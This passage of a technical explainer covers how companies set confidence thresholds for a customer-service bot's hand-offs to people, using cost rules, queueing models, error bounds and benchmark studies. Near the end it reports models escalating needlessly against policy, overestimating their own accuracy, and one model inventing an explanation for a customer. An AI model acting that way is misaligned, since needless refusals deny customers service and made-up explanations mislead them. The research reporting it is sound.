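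The equivalent mistake in customer service is to count the same $6 twice, as a cost of each hand-off and as a saving from each right answer by the bot. With an error cost of $40, this would lower the threshold from 0.80 to about 0.70. Elkan suggests measuring every outcome from the company's position just before the decision.

Since the estimates are uncertain, the company should test how far they can move before the best threshold changes. For a group of drafts of which a share p is right, handing off and answering cost the same when

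- E = H / (q − p)

This break-even cost is $6/(0.95 − 0.74), or about $29, for the drafts with a mean raw score of 0.85, and $75 for those with a mean score of 0.95. A raw threshold of 0.9 is therefore the best in the table for any error cost between $29 and $75, and the company does not need an exact figure within that range.

The estimate of lost customers affects this total most. If 10% of customers leave after a wrong answer instead of 5%, an error costs $60 and the best threshold stays at 0.9. If only 2% leave, an error costs $28, just below the break-even point, and the bot should answer the disputed 500. A wrong estimate this close to the break-even point can change the decision but adds little cost, because answering the 500 costs $3,640 and handing them off costs $3,700.

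Human accuracy needs the same test. If human agents are right 88% of the time instead of 95%, the threshold for a $40 error falls from 0.80 to 0.73, and the bot should again answer the 500. Many companies measure their bot's accuracy carefully but only assume a figure for their staff. In this example, a 7-point error in q matters more than a 50% error in the cost of a wrong answer.

### Different thresholds for different topics

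With a single threshold, the company assigns the same costs to a question about opening hours as to one about cancelling insurance cover. Under the invented costs above, a bot with a compromise threshold of 0.80 would hand off many harmless questions and could still give risky answers about insurance. The company can instead group its topics into a few bands by error cost and set a threshold for each.

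Costs can also vary within a topic. In Elkan's card-payment example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. A bot that issues refunds could use a similar rule. If a wrong refund costs its full amount, the threshold is 0.65 for a $20 refund and 0.93 for a $300 one. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (Elkan, 2001) describes a method for cases in which a system has to estimate both the costs and the probabilities.

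The cost of a hand-off varies too. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that depends on the case. If a question about customs duties has to go to a specialist whose time costs $18 instead of $6, the threshold for a $40 error falls from 0.80 to 0.50. The lower threshold reflects only the more expensive hand-off, since the difficulty of the topic should already show in the bot's score.

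Topics may need separate thresholds even when their costs are the same. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a threshold for each class. If the bot is overconfident on a topic, a higher threshold on its raw confidence scores partly corrects for the overconfidence. If the company has already recalibrated the scores for each topic separately, the thresholds need to differ only where the costs do.

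Thresholds by topic depend on the bot identifying the topic correctly. If it files "I want to stop my cover on Sunday" under opening hours, the message gets a threshold of 0.35 instead of 0.94. A cautious company can use the highest threshold among the topics the message might plausibly belong to. Alternatively, it can average the error costs, weighted by the probability of each topic. If the message has a 30% chance of being about insurance and a 70% chance of being about opening hours, an error costs about $157 on average, which gives a threshold of 0.91. Even a fairly small chance of an expensive topic brings the threshold close to the one for that topic alone.

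### How hand-offs create waiting time

A fixed cost of $6 per hand-off is accurate only if a human agent is always free to take the conversation. When the number of agents is fixed, each extra hand-off also makes other customers wait, and the waits grow much faster than the number of hand-offs.

Call centres estimate waits with the Erlang C formula. The load a is the average number of agents needed to keep up, which is the number of hand-offs per minute times the average length of a chat in minutes. With N agents,

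- average wait = chance of having to wait × average chat length / (N − a)

The chance of having to wait is

- W / (W + sum of aᵏ/k! for k from 0 to N − 1), where W = (aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − a)

Suppose a team has eight human agents whose chats last six minutes on average. At 60 hand-offs an hour, six agents are busy on average and two are free. The chance of a customer having to wait is 36%, and the average wait is 0.36 × 6/2, or about 1.1 minutes. At 70 an hour, only one agent is free on average. The chance of having to wait rises to 64%, and the average wait to about 3.8 minutes. A 17% increase in hand-offs therefore more than triples the average wait. At 80 an hour, the agents have no spare time, and in theory the queue grows without limit.

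The formula assumes that customers arrive at random, that chat lengths vary widely, that each agent handles one chat at a time and that nobody gives up waiting. Real customers do, so the formula overstates waits when the team is close to full capacity.

The length of chats matters as much as their number. As the bot takes over the easy questions, those left for human agents are likely to take longer. If the average chat grows from six minutes to seven, 60 hand-offs an hour produce an average wait of 4.4 minutes. A company that forecasts its staffing from the old average would underestimate this wait.

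Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, modelled the choice of channels, staffing and transfer rules together. In their numerical examples, adding a chatbot did not necessarily reduce the best number of human agents, but it could shift the best policy for those agents towards higher-quality service. The saving from a lower threshold may therefore go towards better conversations with human agents rather than a smaller team.

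### The price of one more hand-off

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, criticise much earlier research for treating the cost of consulting a person as fixed. They argue that in a company with a team of fixed size, the main cost is the delay that each new case causes to the others, which they call the shadow price of capacity.

In the Erlang C example, customers spend a total of 64 minutes waiting in each hour when there are 60 hand-offs an hour, and 267 minutes when there are 70. The ten extra hand-offs add about 203 minutes of waiting, or about 20 minutes each. The customer who is handed off waits about 4 of those minutes, and other customers wait the remaining 16 or so.

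Suppose that a minute of a customer's time costs the company $0.20 in lost goodwill. The table shows the threshold for a $40 error in two situations. In the first, the company pays an outside firm $6 for each conversation, so a hand-off costs the fee plus the customer's waiting time. In the second, the company's own staff are on shift and paid regardless, so avoiding a hand-off saves no wages that day, and the only cost is the waiting time.

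| Rise in hand-offs per hour | Average wait | Extra waiting per added hand-off | Cost of that waiting | Threshold with a $6 fee | Threshold with wages already paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 50 to 60 | From 0.3 to 1.1 minutes | 5 minutes | $0.95 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| From 60 to 70 | From 1.1 to 3.8 minutes | 20 minutes | $4.05 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| From 70 to 75 | From 3.8 to 9.7 minutes | 92 minutes | $18.39 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

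The thresholds in the last column are above the fixed-cost threshold of 0.80 when the team is quiet and far below it when the team is near its limit. A company with idle staff should hand off more often than it would with a threshold based on average costs. But wages count when it plans next year's staffing, because fewer hand-offs would let it hire fewer people.

The threshold falls much less for expensive errors. In the busiest row, a hand-off costs about $24 in total, including the fee. This lowers the threshold only from 0.94 to 0.90 for a $500 error, while for a $10 error the bot should answer everything. Adding a fee to each hand-off for the waiting it causes therefore keeps most places in the queue for customers facing the most expensive errors.

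### Thresholds that follow the queue

If the price of a hand-off depends on the queue, the threshold can change from minute to minute. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best rule for a language model backed by a limited pool of experts:

- threshold = 1 − marginal cost of a hand-off / cost of an error

This is Chow's rule with the marginal cost of a hand-off in the numerator. That cost is the fee for the expert's review plus the expected increase in all future costs from adding one more case to the present queue. If each case costs the same for every minute it waits and the experts complete at most one case at a time, the cost of clearing a queue of b cases is proportional to b × (b + 1)/2. Doubling the queue from 10 cases to 20 raises this value from 55 to 210, so the cost nearly quadruples.

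Wang and Rachev also conclude that the system should pass on even slightly doubtful cases when the team is idle and keep them when the team is busy. Their threshold applies to a risk score, so it rises as the queue grows, which corresponds to a falling confidence threshold.

Whether a long queue is a reason to transfer more or fewer customers depends on whom they are waiting for. Dada and colleagues studied employees who try to solve a customer's problem and can transfer it to an expert. Customers may wait for either, and a long queue for the employee is a reason to transfer sooner. In one extension of their model, transferring customers once the waiting room was half full did nearly as well as the best policy. A bot can talk to almost any number of customers at once, so only the queue for human agents matters, and a long one is a reason to transfer less. Still, the half-full result suggests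 that a company might not need a separate threshold for each queue length. Two or three levels, such as quiet, normal and busy, are easier to test and explain.

A threshold that changes with the length of the queue treats customers differently for reasons that have nothing to do with them. In the 2,000-conversation example, a raw threshold of 0.9 hands off 60% of conversations, so if volume rose from 100 conversations an hour to 117, hand-offs would rise from 60 to 70. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 during the rush cuts them to about 41. But the bot then answers the quarter of customers whose scores fall between 0.8 and 0.9, and it is wrong 26% of the time. In a quiet hour, those customers would have gone to a person, who is wrong 5% of the time. Customers who can write only during a busy lunch hour would get the worse service every day.

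The rush may also have a cause that makes the bot less reliable. If a payment system fails, many customers write at once about a problem the help pages don't yet cover. In Wang and Rachev's model of such periods, the bot is more likely to make errors, which is a reason to hand off more, but the company also expects a longer queue, which is a reason to hand off less. They show that the system should hand off more if the added risk of error outweighs the added cost of congestion.

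The company can limit the unfairness by setting a minimum threshold that applies however long the queue is, or by varying the threshold only for topics in which errors do little harm. It can also tell customers how long the wait is and let them choose between the bot's answer now and a person later. Customers know better than the company what their time is worth, but they don't know how likely the bot is to be wrong unless someone tells them.

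Another option is to improve the bot's answers when the queue is long. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) models a company that decides how much to spend on the chatbot's attempt at each request, with higher spending making success more likely. Spending more when human agents are busy shortens the queue without lowering the standard for an answer. A real bot could do this by switching to a more expensive model or checking its draft several times. Each type of request has its own shadow cost of congestion, because some types take human agents longer than others. The paper assumes that the chance of success rises in proportion to spending, which is unlikely to hold in practice as spending increases. The method was tested only on invented data.

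No threshold can make up for a team that is too small. Suppose a company never lets its bot answer below a certain confidence level, which leaves 85 conversations an hour for people. Eight agents who spend six minutes on each chat can complete 80 an hour, so either the queue keeps growing or the company lets the bot answer below that level. Wang and Rachev prove a general version of this result and conclude that the company then has to hire more people or reduce the number of requests.

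### Learning which cases people handle better

The rule p > q − H/E uses one value of q for all human agents and all requests. But some questions are hard for both the bot and people, and handing those off gains little. Learning-to-defer methods estimate, for each case, whether the system or the person is more likely to be right.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the term "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly*. In their example, a system that detects skin cancer has low confidence on a rare type without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that type, the system should make the prediction anyway. They also prove that the older approach, with a fixed penalty for each rejection, is equivalent to learning to defer when the human's expected loss is the same for every case. Their experiments used partly artificial data and simulated decision-makers, some of them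 biased. A system that learns from a biased person's decisions can hand that person fewer cases from the group they treat unfairly.

Suppose a shop has just launched a new product. Human agents answer 70% of questions about it correctly, compared with 97% of billing questions, and the ratio of hand-off cost to error cost is 0.15.

| Question | Bot's chance of being right | Human agent's chance | Threshold | Decision |
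|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.55 | Bot answers |
| Billing | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.82 | Hand-off |

The bot answers the question with the lower confidence score and hands off the one with the higher score, so no single threshold could produce both decisions. The customer with the product question still has a 35% chance of getting a wrong answer, so the company would do better to train its staff and update its help pages than to adjust the threshold.

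The simplest way to apply this is to train one model to predict when the bot is right and another to predict when people are, then compare their predictions. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail if the system has limited capacity to learn. In their example, there are two groups of cases, and a human handles the larger group perfectly. A simple classifier trained alone fits both groups badly. If it had been trained to account for the human, it could have left the larger group to the person and learned the smaller one well.

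Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier with "defer" as an additional label. If the human was right on a training example, the classifier gets credit for giving the right answer or for deferring. If the human was wrong, it gets credit only for the right answer. The method needs examples of what people decided, but no separate estimate of their accuracy. They tested it on photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays, partly with simulated experts.

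A company that rents its language model usually can't retrain it in this way, but it can train a small separate model to choose between the bot and a person. The unsent drafts from the calibration test can supply the data, but graders would have to mark the human replies too, which would roughly double their work. With only a few hundred conversations, estimating q for each main topic is more realistic than training a model to predict q for each message.

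### Human capacity that changes over time

Human accuracy and availability also vary. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's accuracy as depending on how much work they have already done, and sets lower and upper limits on that work. The method learns when to defer within those limits, so nobody has to tune a threshold by hand. If agents are right 95% of the time in the morning and 88% by the end of a shift, the threshold for an error that costs $40 should fall from 0.80 to 0.73 over the day, although a company might prefer to schedule more breaks.

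*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a method that keeps learning while the experts change. In its hardest setting, an expert's availability varies and their accuracy can drift anywhere between perfect and random. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns which agents are good at which tasks while respecting a long-run limit on each agent's workload. It notes that most earlier methods with such limits learned their rules once, from stored data. Such rules would soon be out of date for a support team whose staff and products change every few months.

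Learning during operation is difficult because the bot's answers are checked only when it hands off the case. Saketos and colleagues give the example of a system in which a few reviewed answers at some confidence level happen to be right. If the system then treats that level as safe, it stops handing off such cases and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Feedback also arrives late because each handed-off case waits in a queue for expert review.

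For each level of confidence, their algorithm uses the lowest accuracy still plausible given the reviews so far. With few reviews, that figure is low, so the system hands off more cases and learns faster, though it still accounts for queue length. At worst, the extra cost of not knowing the accuracies in advance grows roughly with the square root of the number of requests, so four times as many requests would about double it.

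Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm on mathematics and medical questions, with a simulated queue. Accounting for the queue brought no benefit when the experts could clear every case before the next arrived, but when they were slower, an algorithm that ignored the queue did much worse. They assume that experts are always right, so a company using this rule would have to replace the 1 in the threshold with its own estimate of q.

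## Setting the threshold from a limit on errors

Some companies cannot put a price on a wrong answer but can set a limit, such as 2%, on the share of the bot's answers that are wrong. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) starts from such a limit because costs are often hard to estimate. Its example is an autopilot that must decide when to hand control back to the driver. A company with a customer-service bot wants the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate among answered questions within the limit, because that threshold gives the highest coverage.

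The company can find it from a sample of graded conversations:

1. Choose the limit, a confidence level such as 95%, and a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the grades.
2. Sort the conversations by score. For each candidate threshold, count the drafts that score at or above it and how many of them are wrong.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound for each candidate, meaning the highest error rate that is still plausible given those counts.
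4. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If none passes, the sample does not support letting the bot answer under that limit.

The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the procedure uses them only to rank the drafts.

### From an observed error rate to an upper bound

Suppose 500 drafts in the sample score above a candidate threshold and 10 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could easily be higher. A bot that is wrong 2.5% of the time would make 10 or fewer errors in 500 answers nearly 30% of the time.

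The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate b at which so few errors would turn up only 5% of the time. With k wrong answers out of n, it is the solution of

- sum of n!/(j!(n − j)!) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from 0 to k = 0.05

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on language models that grade answers, gives an equivalent formula, which in a spreadsheet is BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k) for k errors in n answers. A threshold that produces 10 errors in 500 answers has a bound of about 3.4%, so it fails a 2% limit.

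If the sample contains no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05, and b is roughly 3/n. Showing an error rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 answers with no errors. The table gives the approximate number of answers needed when the sample does contain errors.

| Wrong answers in the sample | To show a rate below 5% | Below 2% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
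| 5 | 208 | 523 | 1,049 |
| 10 | 336 | 845 | 1,693 |

Only drafts above the threshold count towards these numbers. If the threshold gives 40% coverage, the company has to grade about 2,100 conversations to get 845 answers.

Hoeffding's bound has a simpler formula than the Clopper–Pearson bound, but it gives a higher upper limit on the error rate, 7.5% instead of 3.4% for 10 errors in 500. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, compared the two on trivia questions with a 5% limit. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, no threshold was acceptable under Hoeffding's bound in any of 100 random splits of the data. Under the Clopper–Pearson bound, 96 of the splits had an acceptable threshold, and the model then answered 39% of the questions with an average error rate of 3.7%.

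The bot in the 2,000-conversation reliability table is far from meeting a 2% limit, because even its drafts scored 0.9 or higher are wrong 13% of the time. Suppose the company would accept an error rate of 16%. At a threshold of 0.9, 104 of 800 answers are wrong and the upper bound is 15.1%, so the threshold passes. At 0.8, the observed error rate is 18%, so the threshold fails. The company would choose 0.9, and the bot would answer 40% of conversations.

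### Why trying many thresholds needs a correction

Testing one threshold at 95% confidence leaves up to a 5% chance of accepting it when its true error rate is above the limit. A company that tests 20 thresholds and uses the lowest one that passes has 20 chances to make this mistake. If all 20 were slightly too low and the tests were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. The actual risk is smaller because the tests share many of the same conversations, but it can still be well above 5%.

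The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the candidate thresholds. With five candidates, each one has to pass at 99% confidence. In the example, this raises the bound at a threshold of 0.9 from 15.1% to 16.01%, just above the 16% limit, so that threshold fails.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use binary search to reduce the number of tests. Their procedure tests the middle score in the sorted sample, moves to a lower threshold if it passes or a higher one if it fails, and repeats this within the remaining half. A sample of 2,000 takes 11 tests instead of up to 2,000, so each test is allowed a 5%/11 chance of giving a wrong bound. With a probability of at least 95% over the choice of sample, the true error rate among answered questions is no higher than the bound the procedure reports. The company still has to compare that bound with its limit, because the bound can be above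 the limit if the scores rank answers badly.

The procedure was tested on a network that sorts images into ten categories, with the threshold set from about 5,000 images at a 99.9% confidence level. With a 1% limit on errors, the network accepted 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. For all six limits tested, from 1% to 6%, the error rate on accepted new images stayed below the reported bound.

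*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test, and one of its procedures avoids dividing the 5% by fixing the order of the tests in advance. The company starts with the strictest threshold, tests each at the full 95% confidence, and stops at the first failure. It can end up with a threshold that is too low only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The true error rate at the chosen threshold is therefore within the limit with a probability of at least 95% over the choice of sample. In the example, 0.9 passes with its bound of 15.1%, 0.8 fails, and the company uses 0.9.

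The company should start at a threshold where it expects to accept at least a few hundred drafts, and it should choose that threshold without using the grades. If the strictest threshold accepts only 100 drafts, the bound on the error rate is 3% even if all of them are right. With a 2% limit, the test then fails immediately, and the company never reaches a looser threshold that might have passed.

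Stopping at the first failure is essential. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a fixed list of thresholds with the Bonferroni correction. Their proof doesn't cover their printed algorithm, which tests every score in the sample at the full confidence level and continues after a failure. The rule in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* accepts a threshold only if every stricter one has also passed.

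Drawing new samples until one passes creates the same problem as trying many thresholds. With a 5% error limit on common-sense questions, Dong and Shinnou found no acceptable threshold for the model Vicuna-13B in 86 of 100 random splits. In the other 14, the accepted answers were wrong 5.5% of the time on average. The samples in those splits probably happened to contain unusually few errors.

### What the guarantee assumes

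Both methods' guarantees assume that the sample conversations and the future ones are independent draws from the same population. A sample from March does not cover questions about a product launched in May, and the guarantees no longer apply if the company changes the bot's model or instructions. Fifty conversations about a single payment outage provide less evidence than fifty unrelated ones. If some customers appear in the sample many times, using only one conversation per customer is a simple precaution.

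The limit also applies to errors as the graders judge them. If grading mistakes alone push the bot's apparent error rate above 2%, no sample of any size can show that the bot meets a 2% limit, so the company has to improve the grading first.

### Limits that hold only on average

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee and needs a smaller correction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, designed it for losses that can never increase as a system becomes more cautious. Wrong answers as a share of all conversations meet this condition, because raising the threshold can only remove wrong answers from that count. The company chooses the lowest threshold at which

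- (wrong answers sent + 1) / (conversations in the sample + 1) ≤ limit

If wrong answers are limited to 12% of all conversations, the example bot could use a threshold of 0.8, since (234 + 1)/2,001 is 11.7%. A threshold of 0.7 would exceed the limit, at 16.8%. At 0.8, the bot would meet the limit even though 18% of its own answers would be wrong, because the calculation also counts the 700 customers it handed off.

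The method guarantees that the next customer has at most a 12% chance of getting a wrong answer from the bot, averaged over the next conversation and all the samples the company might have drawn. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that the sample conversations and the next one were equally likely to arrive in any order. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that break this assumption.

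An average guarantee allows some samples to produce a threshold that is too low. In one test of the original method, a system outlined polyps in medical images, with a 10% limit on the share of each polyp it missed. Over 1,000 random splits, the share missed averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded the limit.

Conformal risk control requires a measure of error that never increases as the threshold rises. The error rate among answered questions does not meet this condition, because raising the threshold can remove right answers and leave the wrong ones. "Conformal Risk Control" shows that, for measures like this, the method can exceed the limit by an arbitrary amount.

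*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that if the company takes the lowest threshold at which the sample's error rate is within the limit, the average error rate on new cases is at most the limit plus an allowance. The allowance is small if removing one case from the sample hardly moves the threshold. In a test with 1,000 images and a 10% limit, Angelopoulos estimated the allowance at 0.6 percentage points, so aiming for 9.4% instead of 10% would compensate for it on average.

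Keeping the error rate near the limit on average may not be enough for a company with only one sample. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) tested the uncorrected rule with a 15% error limit on two language models and two sets of questions. The error rate averaged only 16.1% to 17.0%, but it exceeded the limit in 61% to 72% of 100 random splits. Using the Clopper–Pearson bound cut the share of splits over the limit to between 1% and 3%, but also lowered the share of answers accepted by 12 to 20 percentage points.

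The paper's own method falls between the two and becomes more reliable with larger samples. With 100 graded examples, it accepted 30.8% of answers to questions about a passage and exceeded the limit in 26% of splits. With 1,500, it accepted 48.0% and exceeded the limit in 12%. More data does not always help. With a 5% limit and 1,000 examples, the method found no acceptable threshold in 16% of splits on one set of questions and 22% on the other.

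### A sales assistant with a 10% target

Liu and Du used the uncorrected rule to set the thresholds for LoMASA, their simulated sales assistant. On 300 validation episodes, each a short series of changes to a price quote, they looked for the lowest threshold at which no more than 10% of the accepted decisions were wrong. For the faster of the two models, this gave thresholds of 0.739 for committing to a price and 0.619 for involving a manager.

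They then tested the assistant on 500 new episodes with 1,512 decisions. Fixed pricing rules sent 643 of the decisions to a manager regardless of the scores, and the assistant passed another 295 to the salesperson. It handled the remaining 574, or 38%, automatically. It was wrong about the price commitment in 10.6% of these automatic decisions, slightly above the 10% target. This error rate is not exactly comparable with the target, because Liu and Du set a threshold for each question separately, while a decision counted as automatic only if both questions passed and no pricing rule applied.

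A miss of 0.6 percentage points could easily be chance, but the test does not show that the true error rate is within the target. For about 61 errors in 574 decisions, the 95% upper bound is 13%, even if the decisions were independent. If Liu and Du had used a confidence bound, they could have allowed at most 38 errors in 500 accepted validation decisions, instead of 50. Their thresholds would probably have been higher, leaving more decisions to the salesperson. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* also sets a threshold without a confidence bound, using the lowest one that reaches 75% accuracy on validation data.

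The result also depends on how hard the decisions are. The pricing rules alone had the same accuracy as LoMASA on the 574 automatic decisions, so the test gives no evidence that the language model was better at committing to prices. But by sending some deals to a manager, the assistant reduced the number whose profit margin fell below the company's minimum the next day, from 26 to 15.

### Why an average limit does not protect every group

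A limit on the average error rate can hide a high error rate on those risky deals. Liu and Du's counts imply that 57 of the assistant's 574 automatic decisions about whether to involve a manager were wrong, a rate of 9.9%, which is within the target. The assistant involved a manager unnecessarily in 42 deals and missed 15 of the 26 deals that a manager should have seen. It was therefore wrong on more than half of the deals where a mistake could cost the company money.

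The same can happen to customers who ask about a particular topic. Suppose the 800 answers in the top bin of the reliability table cover deliveries and refunds.

| Topic | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 600 | 54 | 9% |
| Refunds | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Both | 800 | 104 | 13% |

The bot meets the 16% limit overall, but one in four customers who ask about a refund gets a wrong answer. If the share of refund questions grows after a holiday sale, the overall error rate will rise, even if the bot is no worse at either topic.

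To protect both groups, the company has to apply the limit to each separately. Testing each topic at 97.5% confidence keeps the combined risk of a false pass at 5%. Deliveries pass with a bound of 11.6%. Refunds fail, so they need either a higher threshold or a person to handle them.

Checking each group separately requires grading many more answers. With a 2% limit on errors, a company needs to grade about 149 answers without finding an error to approve a threshold for all customers together. To approve one for each of ten topics, with a 5% risk of wrongly approving any of them, it needs about 263 error-free answers per topic, or 2,630 in total. A company that can't grade that many could set separate limits for the topics where errors do the most harm and combine the rest. The same applies to customer groups, such as the Spanish speakers in the earlier example.

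### Rare, severe errors

A 2% limit counts every wrong answer equally, but a few errors may be far worse than the rest. An insurer's bot might tell a customer that a policy covers a flooded house when it does not. If the company grades 1,000 answers and finds no such error, the 95% upper bound on its rate is still 0.3%. A bot that answers 100,000 customers a year could then mislead up to 300 of them.

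Showing that fewer than one answer in 10,000 contains a severe error takes about 30,000 graded answers without one. A bot that makes a severe error once in 20,000 answers, half the allowed rate, would probably still fail this test, because a sample of 30,000 has only a 22% chance of containing none. Graders would also have to be extremely accurate, because wrongly marking one harmless answer in 1,000 as severe would produce about 30 false alarms.

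Good results from small tests can therefore be misleading. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a system made 251 decisions without escalating, of which 250 were valid and none was unsafe. The paper calls these results observations, not guarantees. Even if the decisions were independent, finding no unsafe ones among 251 would be compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to 1.2%.

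Ordinary sampling also provides little information about how often a rare error occurs. In one experiment from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), a sample contained no harmful outputs, so the lower Clopper–Pearson bound was zero. The sample could have come from a model that never produces harmful text or from one that does so very rarely.

A company can find severe errors faster by testing the bot on difficult questions, such as claims that fall just outside a policy. These tests can show what to fix, but they don't measure how often customers will ask such questions, so they cannot replace a random sample in the calculation. For some topics, the company may decide that a person should always answer, regardless of the bot's confidence score.

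## Letting the language model decide when to hand off

A bot can also hand off conversations without comparing a score with a threshold. The designers write the hand-off rules into the prompt and give the language model a tool that transfers the conversation to a human agent. The model then chooses at each turn whether to reply, use another tool or transfer the customer, as in *τ-bench*.

Suppose a shop's prompt reads, "Transfer the customer if you are not sure of the answer." The shop has not defined "sure", but the model still has to answer or transfer every time. If it usually answers when its draft has a 70% chance of being right and usually transfers when the chance is 60%, it has an implicit threshold between the two. Nobody at the shop chose this threshold, and the shop can find it only by testing the bot.

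### Measuring an implicit threshold

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the implicit thresholds of eight language models, two from each of four families. The five tasks all came from outside customer service. In four of them, the models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. The fifth, about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, was only a side check.

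Each test had two turns. In the first, the model made a prediction using a hint, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. For each model, the researchers plotted the escalation rate against the accuracy in the hint and fitted a straight line. They took the accuracy at which this line crosses 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold.

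The last column of the table applies the cost rule to these thresholds, assuming that the person is always right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, as a multiple of the cost of escalating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
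| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | No ratio fits |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No ratio fits |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its predictions even if the hint made them certain. Model size did not consistently predict how readily a model escalated. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model escalated much less readily. Switching between two models from the same developer could therefore move a company's threshold by 38 points, even with the same prompt. The thresholds are only rough summaries, though, because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

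The researchers then removed the hints to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalates 30% of loan decisions both without a hint and with an 88% hint, its inferred estimate is 88%. This inference works only if the model's threshold stays the same without the hint. In 201 of 304 combinations of a model and a group of similar cases, the inferred estimate was higher than the actual accuracy.

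Averages could hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but the inferred figure was up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some toxic comments. Overconfidence did not make a model reluctant to escalate. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest inferred accuracy, 97%, but was one of the two most cautious models.

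A company can measure its own bot's implicit threshold in a similar way, using graded conversations with recalibrated scores. Suppose the bot transfers 55% of customers when its draft has a 65% chance of being right, and 40% when the chance is 74%. Its implicit threshold is about 0.68, where its transfer rate crosses 50%. The company should also check how sharply the rate changes. If the bot still transfers 20% of customers when its draft has an 87% chance of being right, many of those hand-offs are unneeded, and an explicit threshold of 0.68 would have prevented them.

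### Telling the model what errors cost

The obvious remedy is to state the costs in the prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, so the best rule is to escalate when accuracy is below 75%. They also had the models reason more before deciding. The table gives the share of decisions that followed the 75% rule.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
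|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, cost ratio and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone improved Qwen's predictions but didn't help overall, because Qwen also escalated less. With both changes, the two models did much better, although GPT-5-mini still got about one decision in eight wrong. This was an easy version of the problem, since the hint contained the accuracy and the model only had to weigh it against the costs.

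The researchers also trained the Qwen model on worked calculations. The trained model reads the accuracy from the hint, multiplies the error rate by the cost ratio and escalates if the result is above 1. For example, with an accuracy of 82% and a ratio of 4, it calculates 0.18 × 4 = 0.72 and acts. The trained model made the right decision 98–100% of the time, even on the film task, which was not in its training data.

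Without the hint, the figure fell to about 84%. The model followed the same steps but invented an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 50, it should escalate unless accuracy is above 98%, so an invented accuracy of 80% usually still leads to the right decision. At a ratio of 4, the invented values were close to the 75% threshold and generally too high, and only 48–68% of decisions were right.

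The training therefore taught the model to do the calculation, but not to recognise when it was likely to be wrong. A company using this method would have to supply a calibrated confidence score, which is a reliable estimate of accuracy, for each conversation. A line of ordinary code could then compare that score with the threshold without arithmetic errors.

### Customers who change the outcome

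How the customer behaves can also affect when a model hands off. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 132 customer-service cases with written policies. A language model played the customer, either with no persona or with one of eight, such as a customer who doubts their own memory or one who asks several questions at once. The detailed results cover 14 of the models.

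The persona that caused the most unneeded hand-offs was a customer who wants to know why something happened. In one case, the bot correctly restores a service that someone had removed by mistake. The customer then asks why it was removed, but the bot's records show only that the removal was an error. Of the 20 models, 17 passed the customer to a manager, although the policy was to close the case. The other three closed it, but one of them made up an explanation.

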